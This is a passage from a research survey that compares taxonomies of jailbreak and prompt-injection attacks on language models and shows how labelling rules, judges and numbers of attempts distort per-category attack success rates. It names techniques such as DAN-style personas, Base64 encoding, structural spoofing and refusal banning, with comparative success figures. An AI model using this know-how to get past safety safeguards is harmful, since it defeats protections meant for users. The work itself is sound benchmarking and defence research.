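Standards and security bodies cover many threats besides jailbreaks, so their categories are broader. NIST AI 100-2 (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is meant to give developers, assessors and policymakers a shared vocabulary. It sorts attacks by type of AI system, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treats jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, separate from instructions planted in documents. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which is for security teams, groups attackers' actions by tactic, meaning the purpose of each step, and lists jailbreaking a language model as one technique among many. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks risks for people who build applications. Its list for language-model applications treats jailbreaking as a form of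 prompt injection, and its 2026 list for agents covers risks such as hijacked goals and misused tools. An organisation can use these schemes to decide who should handle a threat, but they are too coarse for choosing a balanced set of jailbreak prompts.

### What survey categories depend on

Surveys cover far more methods than any benchmark has tested, including attacks that few users would think to post, but their contents depend on what researchers publish. Zhou and colleagues required a clear procedure, full details of the models and measured results, so a prompt that works well but comes with no experiment would not qualify. They also left out minor variations. The table by Xu and colleagues has one entry for DAN and nine for logprob-based attacks.

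Xu and colleagues conclude that logprob-based, strategy-based (human-designed forms of persuasion or framing) and LLM-based attacks dominate jailbreaking. Their count supports this for published methods but doesn't show that these attacks are the most common in use. The logprob-based ones need information that many attackers don't have. A category can also grow because one successful method leads to follow-up papers, as GCG led to AmpleGCG and Faster-GCG.

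Classifying attacks by search method helps with some decisions. A company that exposes token probabilities through its service needs to know which attacks use them, and a tester with a limited budget needs to know which attacks take hundreds of queries. Both are properties of the search procedure and may not be apparent from the finished prompt.

The search method matters to a detector only if it leaves a trace in the text. GCG's strings are easy to recognise, but a role-play prompt may read the same whether a person wrote it, a genetic algorithm evolved it or another model generated it. If researchers treat these as three categories, a detector could appear to handle three kinds of attack when it has learned to recognise only role-play. To avoid this, they can record the search method separately from the technique. Surveys that give each method several labels come close to doing this, but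 many of their labels still combine search method and technique.

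## What the schemes show when mapped onto one another

A reader can check whether similarly named categories cover the same prompts by filing one prompt under every scheme and comparing the results. The example prompt from the first section suits this because it has three separable features: a story around the harmful question, a rule-free character for the model to play, and a cipher that hides one word. We assume that a person wrote the prompt by hand without copying a known template, and that the character is human, not an AI.

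### One prompt under eleven schemes

The table applies each scheme's published definitions. None of these researchers classified this particular prompt, so another reader could dispute some of the placements.

| Scheme | Category of the example prompt | Feature that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives; mismatched generalization | Character; cipher |
| *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* | Mixed attacks | Character and cipher together |
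| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic; orthographic | Character and story; cipher |
| Liu and colleagues | Pretending | Character and story |
| Yu and colleagues | Role play | Character and story |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fictional scenarios; encoding and obfuscation | Character and story; cipher |
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Role-play and template jailbreaks | Character |
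| Hong and colleagues | Intent concealment; obfuscation and encoding | Story; cipher |
| Damianakis and Psounis (PIAtlas) | Scenario framing; obfuscation; instruction manipulation | All three, and the command to answer |
| *JailbreakRadar* | Human-based or obfuscation-based | Who wrote the prompt, or the cipher |
| Shen and colleagues | Whichever community has similar text, if any | None of the three |

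The cipher doesn't appear in the labels from Liu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, or MLCommons. The first two schemes have no category for ciphers. The MLCommons scheme has one, but it allows only one label per attack, and this prompt's label is for a different category. A search for encoded prompts in a collection labelled under any of these schemes would miss this one.

Removing one feature at a time shows what each label depends on. Without the cipher, those three labels stay the same, but the training-domain label changes from mixed attacks to competing objectives. Without the character, the prompt is still pragmatic for Rao and colleagues because the story remains, and it is still role play for Yu and colleagues, whose category includes imagined scenarios. Under the MLCommons scheme it would probably move to a different family, because a harmless-looking story around a harmful request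 counts as content framing.

### What the category counts measure

The number of categories in a scheme depends on the level a reader chooses and on what the researchers were counting. The table lists counts from the broadest level to the finest.

| Scheme | Number of categories | What the finest level counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | Explanations of why attacks work |
| Liu and colleagues | 3, then 10 | Recurring patterns in shared templates |
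| MLCommons | 4, then 8, then 17 | Mechanisms, one per attack |
| Yu and colleagues | 5, then 10 | Recurring patterns in shared templates |
| Rao and colleagues | 5, then 6 | Named examples of techniques at three of the levels |
| Inie and colleagues | 5, then 12, then 35 | Techniques that practitioners described |
| PIAtlas | 6, then 34, then 131 | Forms that techniques take in published attacks |
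| *JailbreakRadar* | 6, then 17 | Published attack methods |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | 29 | Techniques, some of which contain others |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | Persuasion techniques |
| Shen and colleagues | 131 | Groups of prompts with similar text |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 5,688 | Groups of similar descriptions written by GPT-4 |

Some of these counts match only by coincidence. The 131 sub-techniques in PIAtlas are ways of writing an attack, while the 131 communities that Shen and colleagues found are sets of texts that people copied and revised. MLCommons has 17 mechanisms and *JailbreakRadar* tests 17 attacks, several of which could share a mechanism.

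The counts also grow for different reasons. If a user rewrites the DAN prompt in new words but keeps its strategy, the MLCommons scheme and PIAtlas need no new category. Shen's procedure may find a new community because the text is different, and WildTeaming's procedure may produce a new cluster if GPT-4 words its description differently. If a researcher then publishes a program that automates the rewriting, a list of methods gains an entry. A larger count can therefore reflect more copying, more varied descriptions or more papers, without any new way of getting a request answered.

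A multi-label scheme can record more distinctions than its number of categories suggests. Six classes allow 63 non-empty combinations, and Damianakis and Psounis found 41 of them in 4,663 prompt templates from public benchmarks. When they counted techniques too, the same templates had 631 different sets of labels, an average of about seven templates per set. A single-label scheme would need hundreds of categories to record as much.

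### Where role play begins and ends

The term "role play" appears at almost every level of these schemes. Liu and colleagues treat it as a pattern within the pretending type, Yu and colleagues as a whole category, Giarrusso and colleagues as part of a family, Xie and colleagues as a writing style, and Hong and colleagues as one of the weaknesses of models. The schemes also differ in what they count as role play. The table shows how five schemes classify four related devices, where "inside" means that the device belongs to the category named in the first column.

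| Scheme and category | Fictional character | AI without rules | Story around the request | Claimed research purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: pretending | Inside | Inside | Inside, unless the model must continue a text | Inside |
| Yu and colleagues: role play | Inside | Virtual AI simulation | Inside | Disguised intent |
| Giarrusso and colleagues: impersonation and fictional scenarios | Inside | Inside, and also goal conflict | Inside | Inside |
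| MLCommons: role-play and template jailbreaks | Inside | Near the boundary with direct override patterns | Content framing and deception | Inside |
| PIAtlas: scenario framing | Inside | Inside | Inside | Social engineering |

Only prompts that use a fictional character count as role play in all five schemes. Three schemes also class a claimed research purpose as role play, although the model plays no role when a user merely says that a question is for a study. Yu and colleagues and Damianakis and Psounis separate claimed research purposes from role play.

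MLCommons draws the least expected boundary between role-play and direct override. Its role-play category covers unrestricted personas, but Damianakis and Psounis list "DAN-style composites" as a lowest-level category under direct override, beside simple orders to ignore the rules. They describe it as a persona with its own system of rules. A prompt modelled on DAN, the best-known role-play jailbreak, may therefore count as an override in that benchmark.

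### PIAtlas as a common reference

Comparing 44 schemes pair by pair would take 946 comparisons. Damianakis and Psounis avoided this by mapping the categories of 44 schemes onto their own. They began by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They identified six parts, each of which gives one class:

- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or stressing the new one.
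- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, for example with markup that makes the text look like a system message.
- Obfuscation changes how easily a person or filter can read the text.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as authority or urgency.
- Scenario framing changes the role or world in which the model acts.
- Output coercion restricts the form of the reply, for example by banning refusals.

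Damianakis and Psounis connect these parts to six decisions that a model supposedly makes before it acts on a text, such as working out who sent it. They present this as a simplified description of behaviour, not of how a model works internally. They also say that the number of classes could be different. For example, merging social engineering with scenario framing would be possible, but it would lose the distinction between giving a reason and changing the situation.

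An attack must meet four conditions to justify a seventh class. It must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, use a technique that fits no existing class, recur in at least three independent sources, and call for a different kind of defence.

To make the crosswalk, Damianakis and Psounis looked for every published scheme, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks from 2022 to September 2026, and copied the categories of 44 of them verbatim. For each category, they recorded either the matching PIAtlas class and technique or the other axis it describes. They marked categories that could go in several places or that lie only partly on another axis.

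Just over half of the 1,488 categories (779) match at least one class. These totals count a common category such as encoding once for each scheme that includes it. Earlier researchers named structural spoofing least often, and only eight of the 29 schemes that the paper compares most closely have a category for it.

No category needed a seventh class, which Damianakis and Psounis take as evidence that six are enough. This evidence is weak because the classes are so broad. Any text has an apparent source, a degree of legibility and a situation, much as any text has the five linguistic levels that Rao and colleagues use. Damianakis and Psounis also made the placements themselves and report no independent check. Some placements are only the "closest match", including that of Liu's superior-model pattern, whose definition they find vague. They say the attack styles of Rainbow Teaming, the obfuscation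 group of *JailbreakRadar* and Shen's communities would also fit, but they publish no mapping for these.

The crosswalk is more convincing as a description of how the schemes differ. Damianakis and Psounis left the two failure modes of Wei and colleagues out of PIAtlas because those modes explain why attacks work, and mapped the tested methods one at a time. Prefix injection, refusal suppression and style injection, which belong to one failure mode, all fall under output coercion. The request for an article in the style of a particular website, which Wei and colleagues use to illustrate the other mode, also falls partly under output coercion. The Base64 attack belongs under both obfuscation and output coercion because it also asks for an encoded reply. Attacks that control the form of the reply therefore appear under both failure modes, which helps explain why the line between the modes was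 hard to draw.

A mapping between categories can't convert the labels on individual prompts. Liu's attention-shifting type corresponds to any of four PIAtlas classes, depending on the pattern, so someone would have to reread a prompt labeled only "attention shifting" to choose its PIAtlas class.

An earlier, smaller crosswalk by Rao and colleagues has the opposite problem. It places all eight of the Shen communities it considers at the pragmatic level. One of these, "Advanced", includes orders to disregard earlier instructions, which Rao and colleagues elsewhere call semantic. The mapping hides this difference because it gives each community a single level.

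### Several axes inside one scheme

Giarrusso and colleagues define each of their seven families by the main mechanism that gets a prompt past the safeguards, which suggests that the families differ along a single axis. The table lists what the techniques in each family actually change, and the PIAtlas classes that Damianakis and Psounis assigned to that family.

| Family | What changes | PIAtlas classes |
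|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | The role or world, or the stated purpose | Scenario framing, social engineering |
| Privilege escalation | The claimed status of the model or user, or the typography | Scenario framing, social engineering, instruction manipulation |
| Persuasion | The reason to comply, or how often the request appears | Social engineering, instruction manipulation |
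| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | The amount and arrangement of material, or the task | Obfuscation, instruction manipulation |
| Encoding and obfuscation | The form of the text | Obfuscation |
| Goal conflict | The instructions, or the form of the reply | Instruction manipulation, output coercion |
| Data poisoning | The earlier content of the conversation | Structural spoofing, social engineering |

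Six of the seven families contain techniques from more than one class. The exception is encoding and obfuscation, though one of its techniques, embedded prompting, could count as structural spoofing. Data poisoning depends partly on message order, which PIAtlas leaves out. The extra label "automatic attacks" describes a search method.

Families can overlap because they vary different aspects of a prompt. A persuasive argument is still persuasion after an attacker encodes it, so the encoding and persuasion labels are both correct. Giarrusso and colleagues handle this well by allowing several labels per prompt.

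Other families overlap because they lie on the same axis and the boundary between them is unclear. A prompt to simulate an unrestricted AI counts as impersonation, while a prompt to enter a special unrestricted mode counts as privilege escalation. Damianakis and Psounis put both under one technique, persona. A placement rule would help, but allowing two labels would not, because annotators may disagree about whether a prompt describes an AI or a mode.

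Researchers add a category such as "hybrid" when they want one label per prompt but their other categories can occur together. If n categories can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ − 1 − n combinations of two or more. Yu's four ordinary categories therefore leave 11 combinations for "hybrid strategies", and the three failures in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* leave four for its mixed category.

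The schemes differ in how they handle prompts that combine techniques. Wei and colleagues listed three combinations as separate attack methods, while MLCommons postponed those with no clearly dominant technique. Rao and colleagues criticise giving each combination a new category, because a few basic techniques can describe many combinations if a prompt can carry several labels. That approach depends on applying the labels consistently, which they didn't always do with Wei's attacks.

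A scheme that aims for one criterion per branch can still spread one axis across several branches. In Damianakis and Psounis's crosswalk, for example, obfuscation appears in three of the four MLCommons families: perturbation, encoding abuse, and composition and ordering.

### Checking the labels

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a model could apply PIAtlas to prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, labelled 8,663 templates and quoted the words that justified each label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers or where the templates came from. The researchers compared the two sets with a measure called micro-F1:

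micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the labels that both gave, FP those that only the model gave, and FN those that only the author gave.

These scores count individual labels, and agreement on whole prompts was lower. The model and the author assigned identical sets of classes to 87.3 per cent of the records, but identical sets of techniques to only 56 per cent. A rough calculation shows that 56 per cent is consistent with the score of 0.92. Of the technique labels the model assigned, 90 per cent matched the author's, and the model found 94 per cent of the labels the author assigned. If a record has 3.5 techniques, the average in a smaller calibration sample, and errors are independent, the chance of a complete match is about 0.90^3.5 × 0.94^3.5, or 56 per cent.

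Random variation in the model's answers explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers ran the model twice on 64 records, it assigned the same set of techniques both times to 83 per cent of them. The model also assigned more labels than the author did, especially for obfuscation (110 records against 100) and social engineering (142 against 131). Class labels are therefore a reasonable basis for broad comparisons, but an analysis of a single technique needs more checking, as Damianakis and Psounis also advise.

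In a further test, they asked whether prompts built in the same way also lie close together when a program compares their texts. They replaced each payload, the words that state the attacker's request, with a placeholder. A model then converted each of the 4,663 benchmark templates into an embedding, the list of numbers that WildTeaming also used to compare meanings. In one version, they instructed the model to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. A clustering program sorted the results into 33 groups without seeing the labels. The researchers measured the match with adjusted mutual information:

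AMI = (I − E) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E)

I measures how much knowing a template's cluster reveals about its set of labels. E is the value of I expected if the matching were random. H₁ and H₂ measure how varied the clusters and the label sets are. A score of 0 means a match no better than chance, and 1 means identical groupings.

The model scored 0.51 with the instruction and 0.36 without it. Grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from scored 0.40, because each benchmark reuses its own techniques. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without that benchmark, the instructed model's score fell to 0.37, only slightly above the 0.32 for grouping by benchmark.

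The method fails to group the same technique across benchmarks. On the paper's simpler map, which has ten clusters, two templates with identical techniques shared a cluster 98 per cent of the time if they came from the same benchmark. If they came from different benchmarks, they did so 0.3 per cent of the time, far less than the 15 per cent for random pairs. The clusters therefore reflect each benchmark's writing style as well as its techniques. Shen's edit distance has a similar weakness, and replacing it with a comparison of meanings doesn't remove the problem. For now, finding the same technique in prompts by different writers requires a person or a model to read and label them.

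### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

PIAtlas covers prompt injection, so only some of this work applies to jailbreaks. The six parts of a text apply, since a jailbreak prompt also has a situation, a form and perhaps a reason to comply. Most of the placement rules also apply, such as the one for personas. Structural spoofing is more useful in applications, where a model reads documents and tool results that should have less authority than the developer's instructions, but a jailbreak can also use it by inventing earlier turns in which the model complied.

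Similar categories occur at very different rates in the two samples. Scenario framing appears in 13.6 per cent of the benchmark templates, whereas nearly all of the shared jailbreak prompts in Liu's sample use pretending. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Injection benchmarks mostly test whether an agent follows an order hidden in its data, and a persona adds little to that kind of attack.

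A small part of the labelled data allows a more direct comparison. In Agent-SafetyBench, Damianakis and Psounis classified 20 of 24 templates as jailbreaks and report that the other four use instruction manipulation alone. Their table gives the share of the 24 templates in each class, so it's possible to work out the figures for the 20 jailbreaks:

| Class | Jailbreak templates (of 20) | All benchmark templates |
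|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 19 | 99.2% |
| Output coercion | 17 | 8.4% |
| Scenario framing | 16 | 13.6% |
| Social engineering | 8 | 29.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 7 | 35.3% |
| Obfuscation | 3 | 5.4% |

The 20 jailbreak templates average 3.5 classes each, compared with about 1.9 across all the benchmark templates. The jailbreak templates come from one source and include famous ones such as DAN and AIM, so they can't represent jailbreaks in general. They still give some reason to expect that a scheme with one label per prompt loses more information about jailbreaks than about injections.

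### One label or several

Maple and colleagues describe the MLCommons classification rules as deterministic, meaning that each attack should fit only one category. They want each failure to have one name that stays the same between releases. Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare most closely, only four, including the MLCommons scheme, give each attack a single category. The others allow several categories, combine them or record one on each of several axes.

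Damianakis and Psounis argue from their data that attacks are usually combinations. Their templates have a median of two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3 per cent have a single class. They compare a technique to a chemical element and an attack to a molecule. Each short stretch of text has one place in their scheme, with an exception for obfuscation because it can rewrite words that also do something else. The whole prompt carries the labels of all its parts, so it can have several categories even though the categories exclude one another. MLCommons also requires mutually exclusive categories, but applies the requirement to the whole attack.

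The best defence of MLCommons is that the median overstates how many devices the templates combine, since a plain command already counts as instruction manipulation. If that class is excluded, the 38.3 per cent of templates with one class usually have no device left, and another 38.2 per cent have just one. A single label that ignored the command would therefore describe about three-quarters of the templates as fully as several labels would, at the level of classes. Benchmark designers can also choose attacks that have a clear main device.

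That reply is much weaker for attackers who adapt to a defence. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Of these, 22.9 per cent had one or two classes. The other 77 per cent had three or more, nearly always including a command, so a single label would leave something out. The sample over-represents submissions that made the assistant act, which may exaggerate the 77 per cent figure. The 20 jailbreak templates show a similar pattern.

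Choosing a prompt's dominant device is also harder than counting its devices, because it can take an experiment to tell whether the cipher or the character in the example prompt matters more. Assigning multiple labels avoids this judgement, but it doesn't show which device worked either.

Maple and colleagues could still object that a benchmark with hundreds of label sets is unreadable. The objection is serious for techniques, which form 631 sets across 4,663 templates, but less so for classes, because Damianakis and Psounis found that the same few pairs recur. For example, 1,633 templates combine a command with structural spoofing, and 1,360 combine a command with social engineering. A benchmark could name each common combination, which would keep one name per failure and still record the parts. The list would probably be longer for jailbreaks, because the few jailbreaks that Damianakis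 and Psounis labelled combine more classes.

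## Why success rates by category do not compare across papers

A category scheme can change a success rate even when the prompts and results stay the same. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 jailbreak prompts. Forty use only a persona, and 12 of these succeed (30 per cent). Another 40 use only an encoding such as Base64, and 4 succeed (10 per cent). The remaining 20 use both, and 10 succeed (50 per cent). To publish a rate for each technique, the tester has to decide which category the 20 combined prompts belong in.

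| What the tester does with the combined prompts | Persona | Encoding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as persona | 22 of 60 (36.7%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | – |
| Counts them as encoding | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | – |
| Gives them a hybrid category | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | 10 of 20 (50.0%) |
| Gives them both labels | 22 of 60 (36.7%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | – |
| Leaves them out | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | – |

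Every row uses the same 100 model responses, yet the success rate for encoding is 10 per cent in some rows and 23.3 per cent in others. All five rows have published precedents. Two people applying the MLCommons rule about the dominant mechanism could arrive at the first row and the second row respectively. Yu and colleagues have a hybrid category, Giarrusso and colleagues give a conversation every label that fits, and MLCommons leaves out prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism. Leaving out those prompts also lowers the overall success rate from 26 to 20 per cent.

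Persona stays ahead of encoding in every row only because of the numbers in the example. If 16 of the 20 combined prompts had succeeded, counting them as encoding would give encoding 33.3 per cent and persona 30 per cent. The order reverses when more than 14 succeed. Rates that high do occur, since the strongest combination Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 worked for 94 per cent of requests. Two papers could therefore rank the two techniques differently even with identical responses. Readers couldn't resolve the difference from the published rates, which don't show how many prompts used both techniques.

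### Choosing, weighting and merging

The rate for a category also depends on which attacks the testers choose to represent it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, so each attack had 150 cases. In three of the attacks, a language model rewords the request, so a tester might reasonably put them in one category. Under the judge that scores how useful an answer is, the persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues succeeded in 79 cases (52.7 per cent), an attack called rewriting in 34 (22.7 per cent) and PAIR in 31 (20.7 per cent). The category's rate would be 52.7 per cent with the persuasion attack alone, 20.7 per cent with PAIR alone and 32.0 per cent with all three.

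Testers also differ in how well they prepare the attacks. MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on development prompts, while the students in Rome improvised in a single two-hour session. If a category has a high success rate in the first study and a low one in the second, the difference in preparation may be the reason.

Merging categories has a similar effect. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared some of a new model's answers with those of models already tested to predict how easily the new model can be jailbroken. They took 2,666 prompts from MultiBreak, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, and used only the last message of each conversation. GPT-4o sorted the prompts by subject into 19 categories, including one for harmless requests. Helm and colleagues dropped espionage (18 prompts)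 and tax evasion (26) because they were too small. They then merged five other small categories into larger ones, moving weapons and animal abuse into violence, political manipulation into misinformation, and cyberbullying and self-harm into hate speech. That left twelve categories and 2,622 prompts.

Helm and colleagues merged cyberbullying and self-harm into their hate speech category, which has 317 prompts. Each category they merged into another had at most 60 prompts, so up to 120 of the 317 may concern those two subjects. Hate speech and self-harm call for different responses. A model might answer a question about self-harm with supportive advice instead of refusing, and a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count that as a successful jailbreak. MLCommons keeps the subjects separate, and in its results attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 4.08 percentage points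 for hate and 1.99 for suicide and self-harm. A merged category would have shown a rise of about 3 points and hidden that difference.

Helm and colleagues had a defensible reason to merge categories, since they needed enough prompts in each one for stable comparisons between models. They applied the same merges in every experiment and listed them in an appendix. Comparing their "hate speech" success rate with another benchmark's is harder, because the list alone isn't enough to undo the merges. That also takes separate counts of attempts and successes for each original category.

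Averages across categories also depend on the weights used. Violence has 443 prompts and drug manufacturing has 88, so violence has five times the influence if every prompt counts equally, but the same influence if every category does. Helm and colleagues calculate a model's overall rate from the whole set of prompts, but test defences on equal numbers of prompts from each harmful category. By their description, the whole set includes the 254 harmless requests, so a model that answered all of those and refused everything harmful would have a "success rate" of 9.7 per cent.

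### Attempts, judges and definitions

Even if every paper used the same category scheme, the papers would still differ in other ways that affect their success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses medical trials to explain when two success rates can be compared. Researchers use the survival rate in a trial to estimate survival among patients in general, but two-year survival on one treatment can't validly be compared with three-year survival on another, however large the trial. An attack success rate also estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, and what attackers can do, including how many times they can try.

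Chouldechova and colleagues hold that success rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its probability accurately ("measurement validity").

Differences in the number of attempts violate the first condition. The inventors of Generation Exploitation, an attack that only changes the settings for how a model picks its words, reported success on 89 per cent of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 per cent for GCG. But they generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG got one response per request. If each response has a probability p of being unsafe, and the responses are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe response in K attempts is

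1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at only 1 per cent, 392 attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the settings themselves mattered by running 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2 and drawing 49 responses at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made an unsafe response less likely for many requests. For others, they raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

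Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* to Llama 2 7B undisguised, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as unsafe for 83 per cent of the questions. The best attack in *JailbreakRadar* had scored 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe the attack rates as best-of-50 results, but the fixed templates got only one response per question. Still, the result shows that an attack with many attempts has to beat simple repetition before anyone can credit its technique.

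Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers when they asked each of their 50 requests once. When they asked each one 100 times, the usefulness judge found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. In an informal reading by hand, the figure was about 42 per cent.

The number of attempts an attack makes affects comparisons between categories, because some categories contain attacks that make many attempts and others contain attacks that make one. Nguyen and colleagues first tested Vicuna with one response per request for DeepInception, which places the request inside a layered science-fiction story, and up to 25 for rewriting. DeepInception succeeded 32 per cent of the time and rewriting 64 per cent. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66 per cent and rewriting fell to 16 per cent. A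 paper that used these two attacks to represent fiction and paraphrase would show paraphrase 32 points ahead under the first set-up and fiction 50 points ahead under the second. The new limit isn't the only possible cause, because the change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one.

The choice of judge can also change how categories rank. Nguyen's team scored each attack with three judges. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method that rates how specific and convincing an answer is. For an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, the three judges counted 144, 94 and 4 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0, 62.7 and 2.7 per cent. The attack ranked first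 of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B.

Much of the gap comes from replies that neither refuse nor help. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's scoring step had selected for this attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Strictness alone doesn't explain the judges' disagreement, though, since the classifier found no successes for DeepInception, where Qwen3 found 56 in 150.

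Model rankings may change less than attack rankings when the judge changes. Helm and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4o-mini on 38,947 responses from 79 models. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent by keywords and 22.6 per cent by GPT-4o-mini, but the two judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be an identical order). In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna had the highest average under all three judges. A likely reason is that each attack produces its own form of reply, such as a story or a clumsy translation, and judges make different mistakes on different forms. The evidence is modest, since it comes from two studies, one of which covered three models.

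Chouldechova and colleagues show how such mistakes change a rate. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In one example, two models each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Yet it reports 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. It follows that the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and counts 16 per cent of failures as successes on the first model, against 90 and 30 per cent on the second. For the reported rates to be comparable, the judge must have the same rate of each type of error on both models, not just the same accuracy.

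The same arithmetic applies to categories. In the invented example, encoding alone succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If a judge counted every success correctly but also counted a quarter of the failed replies to encoded prompts as successes, it would report a rate of 32.5 per cent, which is higher than the true rate for persona prompts.

Judges can also disagree without making mistakes, because they may apply different definitions of success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates when they prepared the attacks for the MLCommons benchmark, and they think this is partly because the field has no standard definition. Depending on the paper, an attack counts as successful if the model doesn't explicitly refuse, if it makes a real attempt to answer, or if it does what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues also point out that some attacks date from several years ago,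 when models were easier to fool, and that others had been optimised for one family of models.

The choice of model can affect success rates as much as any other factor. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and answers. According to the Qwen3 judge, it succeeded on 44 per cent of requests to Vicuna, 2 per cent to Qwen3 8B and 0 per cent to Llama 2. However, plain requests to Vicuna already succeeded 24 per cent of the time.

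Some requests are also poor tests of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions about political activities in *JailbreakRadar*, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The questions on adult content include a request for tips on using dating apps. A high success rate in these categories may reflect the choice of questions more than the strength of the attacks.

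If researchers keep the label, request and outcome for every prompt, anyone can later recompute the success rates under another category scheme. If they also save the model's responses, a different judge can rescore them. Measuring the effect of extra attempts or a different model requires running the tests again.

### The apparent agreement on encoding

Two very different studies found low success rates for encoding, but their encoding categories have different contents, so they don't necessarily agree that the technique is weak. Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families in the Rome challenge, 9.4 per cent. In the MLCommons benchmark, "encoding and Unicode tricks" was among the four categories with rates between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent, only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

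| Device | Rome challenge | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 and similar codes | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding and Unicode tricks |
| Misspellings and look-alike letters | Encoding and obfuscation | Plain perturbations |
| Paraphrase | Encoding and obfuscation | Plain or transfer text perturbations |
| Trigger phrases | Encoding and obfuscation, or automatic attacks | Transfer text perturbations |
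| Requests placed inside JSON or code | Encoding and obfuscation | Wrappers and schemas |
| Rarely used languages | Encoding and obfuscation | Outside the scheme |

Matching the Rome family would mean pooling four MLCommons categories: encoding, the two perturbation categories, and wrappers and schemas. Wrappers and schemas had a success rate of 32.8 per cent, the second highest in the benchmark. With equal weights, the four categories average between 17.2 and 19.4 per cent, close to the 18.65 per cent for all attacks together, so encoding under the Rome definition would look about average in the MLCommons results. This is only an estimate because MLCommons doesn't disclose how many attacks each category contains.

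Narrowing the Rome family to match MLCommons might change its success rate in the opposite direction, because trigger phrases may account for nearly all of its successes.

Encoding's low rank in Rome is uncertain. Only 13 of its 139 conversations succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.5 to 15.3 per cent, and the observed rates of five of the other six families fall inside that range. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the conversations as independent and each student produced many of them. The family's rate also reflects other techniques, because Giarrusso and colleagues labelled most conversations with several. For example, a failed conversation that combined a misspelling with a persona lowers the rate for both.

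Either low rate could also come from models that couldn't read the encoded requests, a possibility that neither study tested.

The Rome result would count as a replication only if both studies used the same devices in the category, similar requests, a plain version of each request and at least some of the same models. They would also need the same number of turns, since the Rome conversations averaged almost three messages from the attacker and MLCommons uses one. Each model would have to answer harmless questions in the same encodings, to show that it can read them, and someone would have to measure the judge's errors on replies to encoded prompts.

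Giarrusso and colleagues have released their labelled conversations, and anyone can download the eight models that MLCommons tested, so researchers could send those models the encoded prompts along with plain versions. They can't run MLCommons's prompts on the models Giarrusso and colleagues used, because MLCommons keeps its prompts private. Even if the encoded prompts had similarly low success rates, that result would apply only to the models tested. In 2023, Base64 alone worked better on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 than prefix injection or refusal suppression alone.

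### What better reporting could fix

The most direct way to handle combined prompts is to label each axis separately and report results for every combination. In the invented example, the tester would record whether each prompt has a persona and whether it has an encoding.

| | No encoding | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Plain requests (not tested) | 10% |
| Persona | 30% | 50% |

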